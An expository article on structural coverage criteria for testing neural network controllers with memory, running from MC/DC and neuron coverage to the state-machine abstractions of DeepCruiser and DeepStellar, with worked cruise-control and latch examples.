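# Structural coverage criteria for testing recurrent and attention-based neural networks used in control

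## Controllers with memory and the idea of test coverage

A structural coverage criterion specifies which internal parts of a system a set of tests must exercise. In ordinary software these parts are statements and branches; in a neural network they might be neurons or internal states. Coverage is the share of these parts that the tests have exercised. Programmers have used such criteria for decades, and aviation authorities expect them for the most critical flight software. Since 2017 researchers have applied them to neural networks, beginning with neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. Networks with memory that control a machine are harder to test this way, because their behavior at any moment depends on what happened earlier and their mistakes may take a while to do damage.

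### Coverage in ordinary software

The weakest criterion in common use is statement coverage, which requires every executable statement to run at least once. A NASA tutorial (2001) for people who build or approve airborne software illustrates this weakness with two lines of code. The first line divides z by x if x is greater than 1 and y equals 0. The second adds 1 to z if z equals 2 or y is greater than 1. One test, with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first line by mistake, the test would still run every statement and produce the same answer.

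Branch coverage (decision coverage, in NASA's terms) is stricter and requires every decision to come out true at least once and false at least once. For the decision "A or B", a tester can get both outcomes by holding B false and switching A. However, a program that ignores B altogether would also pass those two tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes that particular hole. A condition here is a simple true-or-false part of a decision, such as "x is greater than 1". Each condition must take both values, each decision must have both outcomes, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. For "A and B", three tests are enough:

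| Test | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | false |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and the outcome changes both times. The tester can skip the case where both are false. In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. NASA reports airborne code containing decisions with 36 conditions or more. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

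A test set can satisfy MC/DC and still miss bugs. Suppose an output should be true when x is at most 5000. Tests at x = –30000 and x = 30000 satisfy MC/DC, but a program in which someone had typed 500 instead of 5000 would also pass them. Tests based on the structure of the code also cannot find a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code there to cover. Early theorists hoped for a criterion that would guarantee the correctness of any program that passed an adequate test set. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) recounts that it soon became clear that no computable criterion has the properties this would need.

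The developers of the database engine SQLite report that their test suite achieves 100% MC/DC on the core code. Even so, fuzzers (programs that feed another program large numbers of mutated inputs) began finding many problems in SQLite when a new fuzzer appeared in 2014. Most fuzzers detect only crashes and similar faults, but the researcher Manuel Rigger built some that detect wrong answers and found many of those too, mostly in obscure cases and often in unreleased features. In June 2025, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) recorded a memory-corruption flaw in SQLite's file expr.c. The developers still consider full coverage extremely effective, mainly because it lets them change one part of the code without fear of breaking another.

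Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied how well coverage short of 100% tracks a test suite's ability to find bugs. They built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many small artificial faults each suite caught. Bigger suites have higher coverage and also catch more faults, so a fair comparison has to be between suites of the same size. Among those, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate, and the more demanding criteria did no better than statement coverage. They recommend using coverage to find under-tested code and not as a target.

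### Why coverage needs an oracle

In software testing, an oracle is a procedure for telling correct behavior from incorrect behavior. It might be a formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person who looks at the output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that nearly four decades of progress in generating test inputs automatically had done nothing to provide oracles. Zhu and colleagues note that coverage doesn't depend on whether the tests pass. A test suite in which every test fails can have the same coverage as one in which every test passes.

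A convenient way to test a neural network classifier is to slightly alter an image whose correct label is known and require the same label. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, found that all the testing methods they reviewed related to this kind of oracle. A controller seldom comes with a correct label for each action, since several different actions may be acceptable, but a tester can usually judge the whole run.

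### A controller in a closed loop

A controller maps observations to actions at each time step. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, it is called a policy. The physical system it controls is the plant. The two form a closed loop because the controller's actions change the plant, and so change what the controller observes later.

Adaptive cruise control is a good running example. It holds a car at the speed the driver has chosen, unless the car must slow down to keep its distance from a slower one ahead. The conventional version in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) takes the distance to the car ahead, the car's own speed and the chosen speed, and outputs an acceleration command. Researchers also use a neural version as a benchmark for verification tools. The one in *Closing the Loop* (2026) is a small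 network with five layers of 20 units. It takes five inputs: the chosen speed, the desired time gap to the car ahead (1.4 seconds), the car's own speed, the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) gives equations for the plant in this benchmark. Six variables describe it, namely the position, speed and acceleration of each car, and a run lasts 50 steps of a tenth of a second. The safety rule is

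$$\text{gap} \ge 10 + 1.4 \times \text{own speed}.$$

At 30 meters per second, the car therefore has to stay 52 meters back. This rule can serve as the oracle, so a run fails if the car breaks the rule at any step.

In these equations a command changes the car's acceleration at the next step, its speed one step later and its position one step after that, so even the quickest mistake takes a moment to show. Most take much longer. Suppose both cars are doing 30 meters per second with 62 meters between them, which is 10 meters more than the rule requires. For one second the controller commands 2 m/s² more acceleration than it should, and then its commands return to normal. Ignoring air resistance, the car ends up 2 meters per second too fast. The extra speed raises the required gap by 2.8 meters, and the real gap shrinks by another 2 meters every second. The car violates the distance rule about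 4.6 seconds after the mistake began, some 36 steps after the last bad command. A good controller would brake in the meantime, but when a failure does occur, a tester who inspects only the step at which the oracle reports it will miss the commands that caused it.

A crash can become unavoidable before it happens. A car traveling at 30 meters per second that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 meters to stop. If it is 60 meters from a stationary obstacle, it will hit the obstacle in nearly three seconds even under full braking, and no action available to the controller can prevent this. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes automatic repairs to a learned cruise controller that fell close to the boundary of the "losing set", which usually means the states from which failure is unavoidable. If that pattern is general, the tests worth having are those that bring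 the plant near such a boundary while the controller can still avoid failure.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

The neural cruise controller in *Closing the Loop* is a feed-forward network, so it computes each action from the current input alone. This works because the difference in speed is one of its inputs. If it had only the conventional controller's three readings, their values at one moment would not be enough to distinguish a car ahead that is holding its speed from one that is braking hard, because those cases differ in how the distance has been changing. The conventional controller handles this with a PID rule, which keeps a running sum of past errors and also responds to how fast the error is changing. A neural controller with the same readings would need some form of memory.

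A recurrent network gets it by carrying a vector, the hidden state, from each time step to the next. With $x_t$ for the input at step t, $h_t$ for the hidden state and $y_t$ for the output, the update is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t).$$

Training fixes the functions f and g. After that, only the hidden state changes, so anything the network retains from the past has to fit in it.

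The best-known recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries two vectors. The cell state $c_t$ serves as long-term memory and the output $h_t$ as short-term memory; since both pass to the next step, both count here as part of the hidden state. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, give an update equivalent to this one:

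$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(U_f\,h_{t-1} + V_f\,x_t + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i\,h_{t-1} + V_i\,x_t + b_i)\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o\,h_{t-1} + V_o\,x_t + b_o)\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(U_c\,h_{t-1} + V_c\,x_t + b_c)\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The circled dot multiplies vectors entry by entry, and training sets the matrices U and V and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each gate is a vector of fractions that scale the entries of another vector. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each entry of the old cell state to keep, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much new material enters the cell state, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state passes to $h_t$.

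Small differences in the forget gate compound over time. If an entry's gate stays at 0.99, about 60% of the entry's original content remains after 50 steps, the length of a run in the cruise control benchmark, compared with about 0.5% if the gate stays at 0.9.

### Attention

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, handles the past differently. It takes in a whole window of inputs at once and uses a mechanism called attention to combine them. From each position in the window the network computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. Stack these into matrices Q, K and V, write d for the length of a key, and the formula is

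$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

For each position, attention compares the position's query with every key to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. The softmax function computes the weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the attention weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Even a score of 0 gives a positive weight, so every position included in the softmax has some influence, though it may be tiny.

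A transformer policy's memory is a window that typically holds the most recent observations, often with the corresponding actions. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and the window covers 20 steps, the controller can use the last two seconds of history. An observation 19 steps old can have as much influence as the newest one, but it drops out of the window at the next step. In an LSTM, the gates control whether older information fades or persists.

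### Three places where history can sit

The past can therefore affect a control system's next action by three routes, and it is easy to mix them up.

Depending on its design, a control system can carry the effects of past events in up to three places. The first is the plant. A car's speed and the gap ahead of it, for example, result from everything drivers and controllers have done so far, even if the controller has no memory. The second is the hidden state, the vectors that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. The third is the input window, a series of past observations that the controller receives afresh at every step.

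| Controller | Plant | Hidden state | Input window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, current reading only | yes | no | no |
| Feed-forward network, last few readings | yes | no | yes |
| LSTM, current reading only | yes | yes | no |
| Transformer over a window | yes | no | yes |

The distinction affects how a tester repeats a test. With the memoryless cruise controller, the tester only has to return both cars to the same positions, speeds and accelerations. With an LSTM, that may not be enough, because the same traffic situation can produce gentle braking or none, depending on the hidden state. The tester also has to restore the hidden state, or replay the run from the start. With a transformer, the tester has to restore the contents of the window.

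Memory also affects what coverage can mean. A long drive may cover many speeds and gaps while the LSTM's hidden state hardly changes, or the reverse. A criterion that measures only one kind of variety may miss the other.

### What people use coverage for

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and describe two purposes that coverage serves.

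The older use of coverage is to judge whether a test set is adequate. Coverage is a number between 0 and 1, and a team can make it a stopping rule by testing until it reaches a chosen threshold, such as 90%. If coverage falls short, the items on the list that the tests haven't covered suggest what to test next.

Coverage can also guide the generation of new tests. A tool starts from a few seed inputs, alters them, runs the network on the results and keeps the altered inputs that raise coverage as seeds for the next round. For cruise control, the seeds might be speed profiles for the car ahead, and the tool would keep a new braking pattern if it drove the network into an internal state that no earlier run had reached. The oracle separately marks which runs failed. All of this assumes, as Guo and colleagues state explicitly, that tests with higher coverage are more likely to uncover errors.

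A criterion may be good for one of these purposes and poor for the other. NASA's tutorial accepts only the first. It says engineers should write tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to see what those tests left out. Tests written from the code are suspect because engineers may be tempted to take whatever the code outputs as the expected answer. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, raises a related concern about automatic tools. These tools have become good at producing tests that satisfy a criterion, but those tests aren't necessarily good at finding faults.

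## 2017 to 2018: neuron coverage, and what it misses when a network has memory

Ordinary code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network, because the code does the same multiplications and additions whatever the network has learned. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and in every case the ten inputs executed all the lines of the Python code. Different inputs activate different neurons, and the same ten inputs activated at most 34% of the neurons in any network. In each of three networks that steer a car from camera images, they activated less than 4%.

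### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of tests and out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on test x. With a threshold t, neuron coverage is

$$\text{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N : \text{out}(n,x)>t \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all x", which would count only the neurons that every test activates. The authors' definition in words and their experiments use "at least one".)

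They also built a tool that generates tests by taking an input on which several networks agree and changing it in small steps. Each step pushes one network away from the others' answer and raises the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The tool uses disagreement as its oracle, because if three networks trained for the same job give different answers, at least one of them is probably wrong.

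All 15 networks were feed-forward. They classified handwritten digits, photographs, PDF files and Android apps, or computed a steering angle from a single camera image. From 2,000 starting images, the tool found at least 1,720 disagreements for each steering network. But these were separate images, with no moving car, so a wrong angle never affected the network's next input.

To test whether the coverage part of the search helped, Pei and colleagues ran the tool on handwritten digits three times with it and three times without. With it, the tool found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in the first pair of runs), but the altered images differed more from their originals. Pei and colleagues count this as greater diversity, but bigger changes to the pixels don't necessarily mean more kinds of mistake.

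### A scale for each neuron

In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues objected to using one threshold for every neuron. Some neurons usually output large values and others small ones, so the same threshold can be trivial for the first group to exceed and unreachable for the second. Pei and colleagues had also rescaled each layer's outputs separately for each input, so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. The most active neuron in a layer therefore scores 1 however weakly it responds.

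Ma and colleagues instead run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. They build several criteria on that range:

- k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and requires the tests to reach every section.
- Neuron boundary coverage requires each neuron to go below its range on some test and above it on some test, which makes two items per neuron.
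- Strong neuron activation coverage requires only the upper half of that.
- Top-k neuron coverage requires each neuron to be among the k most active in its layer on at least one test.

If $S_i^n$ is the i-th section of neuron n's range, k-multisection coverage is

$$\text{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S_i^n : \text{out}(n,x)\in S_i^n \text{ for at least one } x\in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

If a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, three tests that produce outputs of 1, 3 and 12 cover two of its five sections and its upper boundary. Its lower boundary may be impossible to cover, because many neurons can't output anything below 0.

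Ma and colleagues tested three small networks for handwritten digits (LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5) and two large ones for photographs (VGG-19 and ResNet-50), all feed-forward. They measured the coverage of ordinary test images, then added adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. On LeNet-4, one kind of adversarial example raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. Neuron coverage hardly changed, and they conclude that their criteria detect something it misses.

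The comparison is flawed because adding the adversarial examples also doubled the test set, from 10,000 images to 20,000, and there was no control group with another 10,000 ordinary images. Some of the increase may therefore come from the larger number of images. This effect is obvious in another measure, the number of distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers. On VGG-19, 5,000 ordinary photographs produced 4,999 combinations, so this measure mostly reflected the number of photographs.

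### MC/DC for neural networks

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion that requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. In the adapted version, a neuron is a decision, and the neurons in the layer before it are its conditions. The networks in the paper mostly used ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and output 0 for a negative one. A neuron changes sign when it switches between these two modes.

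Each of their four criteria lists pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, and it takes two tests to cover a pair. Between the two tests, the following has to happen:

| Criterion | Earlier neuron | Rest of its layer | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | no sign changes | changes sign |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps sign | no sign changes | changes sign |
| Sign-value | changes sign | no sign changes | changes value, keeps sign |
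| Value-value | changes value, keeps sign | no sign changes | changes value, keeps sign |

The tester decides how large a change of value has to be. The criteria also work for groups of neurons, but single neurons are the simplest case. Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage, since the later neuron must be active in one of the two tests, but full neuron coverage doesn't imply full sign-sign coverage.

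Sign-sign coverage is still much weaker than the original MC/DC, as an example in the paper illustrates. Three neurons feed a later one with weights 2, –7 and 1. On the first test they output 0.4, 0 and 0, so the later neuron receives 0.8 and is active. On the second they output 0, 2 and 0, so it receives –14 and is inactive. Of the three, only the first has changed sign, because a sum of exactly 0 counts as positive, so the two tests cover the pair formed by the first neuron and the later one. But the –14 comes entirely from the second neuron. If the first alone had switched off, the later neuron would have received 0 and kept its sign. Sun and colleagues describe the criterion as evidence that the earlier neuron independently affects the later one, but their example meets the criterion without that effect.

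On ten small networks for handwritten digits, the generated tests reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. The experiments also included larger image classifiers. The number of neuron pairs grows quickly with layer size, since two layers of 100 neurons form 10,000 pairs. Keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each neuron gave similar results on the small networks.

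### A latch that the tests never release

None of those networks had memory. A very small controller is enough to see what changes when one does.

Suppose a cruise controller has an alarm unit a, which is on whenever a sensor reports an obstacle, and a latch m, which keeps the car slow afterwards. The latch turns on with the alarm and stays on until the driver's reset arrives without an alarm. With $r_t$ for the reset, 1 for on and 0 for off,

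$$m_t = a_t \text{ or } (m_{t-1} \text{ and not } r_t).$$

The state is a pair (a, m). The state (1,0) can't occur, because an alarm always turns on the latch. That leaves three states and eight possible transitions. The last column marks the transitions exercised by a test that starts from (0,0) and supplies the inputs quiet, alarm, quiet, where "quiet" means neither an alarm nor a reset.

| From | Input | To | Exercised? |
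|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | no alarm | (0,0) | yes |
| (0,0) | alarm | (1,1) | yes |
| (1,1) | alarm | (1,1) | no |
| (1,1) | quiet | (0,1) | yes |
| (1,1) | reset | (0,0) | no |
| (0,1) | alarm | (1,1) | no |
| (0,1) | quiet | (0,1) | no |
| (0,1) | reset | (0,0) | no |

The test activates both units, so neuron coverage is 2 of 2. It also visits all three states, but it exercises only three of the eight transitions and never releases the latch. A controller that ignored the reset button would pass, as would one whose latch released by itself after two quiet steps, possibly with the obstacle still ahead.

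The finer criteria don't help much. Each unit has only two values, so a quiet step followed by an alarm covers both halves of each unit's range, and neither unit can leave its range, as boundary coverage requires. MC/DC does better if the tester treats the latch's old value as one more condition. To show that the reset matters, the tests must then include two steps that both begin with the latch on and have no alarm, one with a reset, which releases the latch, and one without. However, Sun and colleagues defined their criteria for feed-forward networks and tested them only on those networks.

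Ten inputs are enough to cover all eight transitions. Starting from (0,0), the inputs are quiet, alarm, alarm, quiet, quiet, alarm, reset, alarm, quiet, reset. This longer test would catch both of the faults above.

A test that covers all eight transitions can still miss a fault that takes time to build up. Suppose the latch holds the car 5 meters per second below the speed the driver has chosen, and the controller keeps a running sum of the shortfall, starting from 0 each time the latch turns on. At ten steps a second, each step adds 0.5 to the sum. When the latch releases, the controller adds a hundredth of the sum to its acceleration command. In the ten-step test, the latch is never on for more than five steps in a row, so the sum never exceeds 2.5 and the extra acceleration is at most 0.025 m/s², too little to notice. After a minute with the latch on, the sum is 300 and the car lunges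 forward with an extra 3 m/s². Control engineers call this kind of fault integral windup. Both releases count as the same transition, so the ten-step test covers that transition without exposing the fault.

k-multisection coverage would help somewhat here. If the sum were a neuron's output and the training data included long holds, the criterion would require tests with long holds too, but none of those tests would have to end in a release.

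### What gets lost

Neuron coverage pools activations over all tests. Applying it naively to a recurrent network also pools them over all time steps, which discards their order and duration. An alarm followed by a reset leaves the latch off, while the reverse order leaves it on, but both sequences activate the same two units. Similarly, a neuron active for one step counts the same as one active for a minute.

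Pooling also discards information about which units are active together. A single alarm activates both units of the latch controller in one step, which gives full neuron coverage. The latch's memory affects the controller only after the alarm stops, and a test consisting of one alarm ends before then. Top-k combinations would preserve some of this information within a time step, but not the order of the steps.

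### Does unrolling solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to unroll the network, treating a recurrent network run for n steps as a feed-forward network with n copies of its layers. Ma and colleagues suggest this in a footnote. A tester can then count each copy of a neuron separately, so that activation at step 3 and activation at step 40 count as separate coverage targets.

Unrolling does not help with the latch. The latch has 2n neurons to cover when unrolled for n steps. A single test in which the alarm sounds at every step activates all of them, but it never requires the latch to hold its state after the alarm stops, or to release it. Unrolling records when each neuron was active, but neuron coverage still considers each copy separately.

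*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) had already tried unrolling on Chauffeur, a real steering model. In Chauffeur, a convolutional network extracts features from each camera frame, and an LSTM computes the steering angle from the features of 100 consecutive frames. The researchers altered 1,000 recorded images in seven ways, such as blurring or rotating them, and measured how many more neurons became active. In the convolutional network, the typical increase ranged from 0.67% to 134%, depending on the alteration. In the LSTM, the typical increase was between 0 and 0.39%, or two neurons at most.

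Tian and colleagues attributed this to the LSTM's retention of earlier inputs and left the problem for future work. Another possible explanation is that the unaltered images had already activated almost every neuron in the LSTM, leaving little to gain. An increase of two neurons is 0.39% of a baseline of about 510, and they list 513 neurons for the LSTM, though the two numbers may not count the same things. The convolutional part started from about 150 of its 1,427 neurons. Under either explanation, coverage would have given a tool that searched for higher coverage almost no guidance in the part of the controller that has memory.

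Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), who worked on speech recognition, rejected unrolling on more general grounds in *DeepCruiser*. They point out that the number of layers changes with the length of the input, which makes coverage hard to calculate. For example, a controller with 100 recurrent neurons has 5,000 neuron copies to cover in a 50-step run and 60,000 in a 600-step run, so tests that cover everything in the short run score about 8% on the long one. The tester could avoid this by pooling each neuron's copies, but that brings back plain neuron coverage.

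They also object that unrolling ignores the network's internal states. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the unrolled network contains every hidden value at every step. But the objection does apply to neuron coverage on the unrolled network, which doesn't account for the hidden state as a whole or the transitions between states.

*DeepStellar*, a follow-up by Du, Xie and colleagues, adds that a layer in an ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed role, whereas a layer in an unrolled network often plays different roles for different inputs. The unrolled layers are copies with the same weights, but the data reaching a given copy varies from run to run. Step 20 may fall in the middle of a word in one recording and in a pause in another. In a drive, it may be hard braking or steady cruising, so covering a neuron "at step 20" means little if that step has no particular significance.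 This objection is weaker when every run follows the same schedule, as in a docking maneuver that always starts from the same distance.

Their last objection is size. An hour of driving at ten steps a second is 36,000 steps, and copying those 100 neurons at each step gives 3.6 million neurons. The list of MC/DC-style pairs between successive copies would have about 360 million entries.

These objections mostly disappear when the horizon is short and fixed. If a controller clears its hidden state before every decision and reads exactly the last 20 observations, the unrolled network always has 20 copies, the last copy always handles the newest observation, and 100 neurons produce only 2,000 items to cover. Unrolling is reasonable in this case, preferably with a criterion that covers combinations of neurons. Chauffeur also uses a fixed window, of 100 frames, so varying input lengths can't explain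 its poor result.

However, many recurrent controllers carry their hidden state through the whole drive. A tester can still cut the drive into stretches of 20 steps, but must then supply a hidden state at the start of each stretch, and many of the possible values could never arise on a real road. Du and colleagues instead built coverage from the hidden states that a network actually passes through. In *DeepStellar*, they report that tests guided this way found far more adversarial examples than neuron coverage on an unrolled network did.

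## 2018 to 2024: covering the states and transitions of a recurrent network

The latch controller has three states and eight transitions, few enough to list by hand. A recurrent network that transcribes speech may carry a hidden state of thousands of numbers from one step to the next, and that state hardly ever repeats exactly. DeepCruiser (2018) and its successor DeepStellar (2019), both by Du and colleagues, divide the space of hidden states into cells and treat all the hidden states in a cell as one. The result is a state machine with a finite number of states and transitions to cover.

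### Building the state machine

Both tools build the machine in five steps:

1. Run training data through the trained network and record the hidden state after every step. The hidden states from one input sequence form a trace.
2. Apply principal component analysis to the recorded states. This finds the direction in which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keep the first k directions, so that each hidden state becomes a point with k coordinates.
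3. Divide the range of recorded values along each direction into m equal intervals. This cuts the space into mᵏ cells.
4. Treat all hidden states in the same cell as one abstract state. Only cells that the training traces visited belong to the machine.
5. For every step in the traces, note the cell where it began and the cell where it ended. Each such pair is an abstract transition.

Suppose k is 2, m is 5 and the recorded values run from –1 to 1 in both directions, so each interval is 0.4 wide. The point (–0.7, 0.1) lies in the first interval in one direction and the third in the other. If the next hidden state is (–0.7, 0.3), the network has made a transition to a neighboring cell. If the training traces contain 200 steps from the original cell and 30 of them end in the neighboring one, the transition has a probability of 0.15.

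These probabilities make DeepStellar's model a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. DeepCruiser uses a Markov decision process, in which it also depends on the input. The tool divides the inputs into cells too, and estimates the probability of moving from state s to state s′ on an input in cell x as

$$\Pr\nolimits_x(s,s')=\frac{\text{training steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ with an input in } x}{\text{training steps from } s \text{ with an input in } x}.$$

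For a controller, the inputs are worth keeping in the model's transitions. Suppose a latch can release either because the driver resets it or because of a fault. A model that ignores inputs treats both releases as the same transition, so tests can cover it without a single reset. DeepStellar dropped the inputs, and *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, by Du, Xie and colleagues, listed adding them to the transitions as future work.

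### The coverage criteria

Write $S_M$ and $D_M$ for the abstract states and transitions that occurred in training, and $S_T$ and $D_T$ for those that occur in the tests. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are

$$\text{BSCov}=\frac{|S_T\cap S_M|}{|S_M|},\qquad \text{BTCov}=\frac{|D_T\cap D_M|}{|D_M|}.$$

The latch controller's three states can serve directly as abstract states. If training exercised all eight transitions, the test consisting of quiet, alarm and quiet scores 100% on state coverage and 37.5% on transition coverage. Transition coverage could also help with the windup fault, in which a long hold makes the car lunge when the latch releases. If the grid divides the running sum into intervals, a release after a one-minute hold is a different transition from a release after half a second. Full transition coverage then requires tests of both, if both occurred in training.

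The weighted versions give each state or transition a weight w:

$$\text{WSCov}=\frac{\sum_{s\in S_T\cap S_M}w(s)}{\sum_{s\in S_M}w(s)},\qquad \text{WTCov}=\frac{\sum_{(s,s')\in D_T\cap D_M}w(s,s')}{\sum_{(s,s')\in D_M}w(s,s')}.$$

By default, a state's weight is the share of recorded hidden states that fall in its cell, and a transition's weight is its probability, so weighted coverage favors common behavior. Suppose resets account for 5% of the training steps from state (1,1) of the latch and 8% of those from (0,1). Tests that cover everything except these two resets score 75% on basic transition coverage but about 96% on the weighted version. Du and colleagues also tried inverted weights, which should favor rare states and transitions. But in their results for the two digit-reading networks described below, the inverted scores add almost no information, because inverted state coverage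 is almost exactly proportional to basic state coverage and inverted transition coverage nearly equals the basic version.

The fifth criterion, n-step boundary coverage, concerns cells that training never visited. The distance between two cells is the number of intervals between them, added up over all k directions. With $B_n$ for the unvisited cells at most n steps from the nearest visited one,

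$$n\text{-SBCov}=\frac{|S_T\cap B_n|}{|B_n|}.$$

DeepCruiser adds a criterion called input space coverage, which requires the tests to give the network, in each state, every kind of input it received in that state during training. In the latch example, this could include an alarm and a reset at the same step, in which case the latch should stay on. The ten-input test that covers all eight transitions never includes both at the same step, so a controller that let the reset override the alarm would pass it.

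### How the grid changes the score

Du and colleagues tested DeepStellar on four networks, none of which is a controller. Two are versions of DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recognizer. Version 0.1.1 has about 123 million trainable parameters and processes recordings both forwards and backwards, which a controller can't do because it would need future observations. Version 0.3.0 processes them only forwards. The other two are small networks that read MNIST handwritten digits one line of pixels at a time. One is an LSTM and the other is a GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler design that carries only one vector between steps.

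The table gives the coverage of the same 100 test recordings on DeepSpeech 0.1.1 with three different grids.

| Grid (k, m) | Abstract states | Transitions | State coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 10) | 595 | 13,643 | 67.9% | 23.5% |
| (6, 10) | 65,550 | 2,567,944 | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| (6, 20) | 1,373,236 | 23,057,145 | 1.7% | 0.1% |

The recordings visit about 400 known states on the coarsest grid and about 23,000 on the finest, but the total number of states grows much faster than the number visited as the grid gets finer. A target of 90% state coverage therefore means very little unless the team also specifies the grid, because it can raise its score by choosing a coarser one.

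A very fine grid can also produce a machine that is close to a plain list of the training traces, so covering it would mean repeating them. With k = 6 and m = 40, the machine for the digit-reading LSTM has 194,765 states and 213,978 transitions, or about 1.1 transitions per state.

The choice of grid also affects how effective a tool appears. In DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues started from 100 recordings and spent 12 hours searching for higher state coverage. With k = 3 and m = 10, coverage rose from 26.1% to 43.2%. With m = 100, it rose from 5.5% to 28.4%, and they concluded that the tool is more effective on finer grids. The relative increase is far larger on the finer grid, but mostly because coverage started lower there. The gains were 17 percentage points with m = 10 and 23 with m = 100.

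Du and colleagues also compared adversarial recordings with recordings altered in ordinary ways, such as by adding noise or changing the speed. They added 1,100 of one kind or the other to the 100 originals, so the ordinary alterations served as the control group that DeepGauge lacked. On the (3, 10) grid, state coverage was almost the same for both kinds (74.1% for adversarial and 74.5% for ordinary), but transition coverage was higher for the adversarial recordings (44.0% against 37.9%). On the (6, 20) grid, state coverage was higher for the adversarial recordings (13.9% against 7.2%), but transition coverage was 0.4% for both. The adversarial recordings also had larger transcription errors on average, which Du and colleagues suggest may explain some of the difference.

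No single grid is likely to suit every network. Du and colleagues also used the cells to detect adversarial examples, by comparing the cells an input's states fall in with those for ordinary inputs that get the same answer. They scored the detectors on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For DeepSpeech 0.1.1, comparing states on the (3, 10) grid scored 89%, while the (3, 80) grid scored exactly 50%. For the digit-reading LSTM under one type of attack, the finer grid was better, at 97% against 90%. A tester choosing a grid for a new controller would first have to collect some failures and see which grid detects them best.

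Refining the grid may not make the cells behave like real states. Kolen raised this objection in *Fool's Gold* in the 1990s, when researchers were already extracting state machines from recurrent networks. In automata theory, two states are equivalent only if they produce the same outputs for every future input sequence, and hidden states in the same cell need not meet that condition. Kolen ran a small recurrent network from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the network's two outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole region the network's state moves through. His example is chaotic, and a well-trained controller may be much steadier, but one visit to a cell still doesn't guarantee that the controller will behave the same way from every state in it.

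### Does the search find failures?

Du and colleagues then used the criteria to generate tests for the two digit-reading networks. Their tool started from 100 correctly classified images and altered them in ways that shouldn't change the digit, such as small rotations. It counted misclassified images as failures and kept the others as seeds only if they covered something new. Each search ran for six hours on the (3, 10) grid, and the results in the table are averages over five runs. In the table, DeepTest is the tool that uses neuron coverage on an unrolled network.

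| Search | LSTM: transition coverage | LSTM: failures | GRU: transition coverage | GRU: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 53.4% | 87,596 | 42.8% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 96.4% | 41,614 | 93.9% | 35,228 |
| Random | 73.9% | 2,219 | 71.8% | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 26.2% | 300 | 21.3% | 244 |

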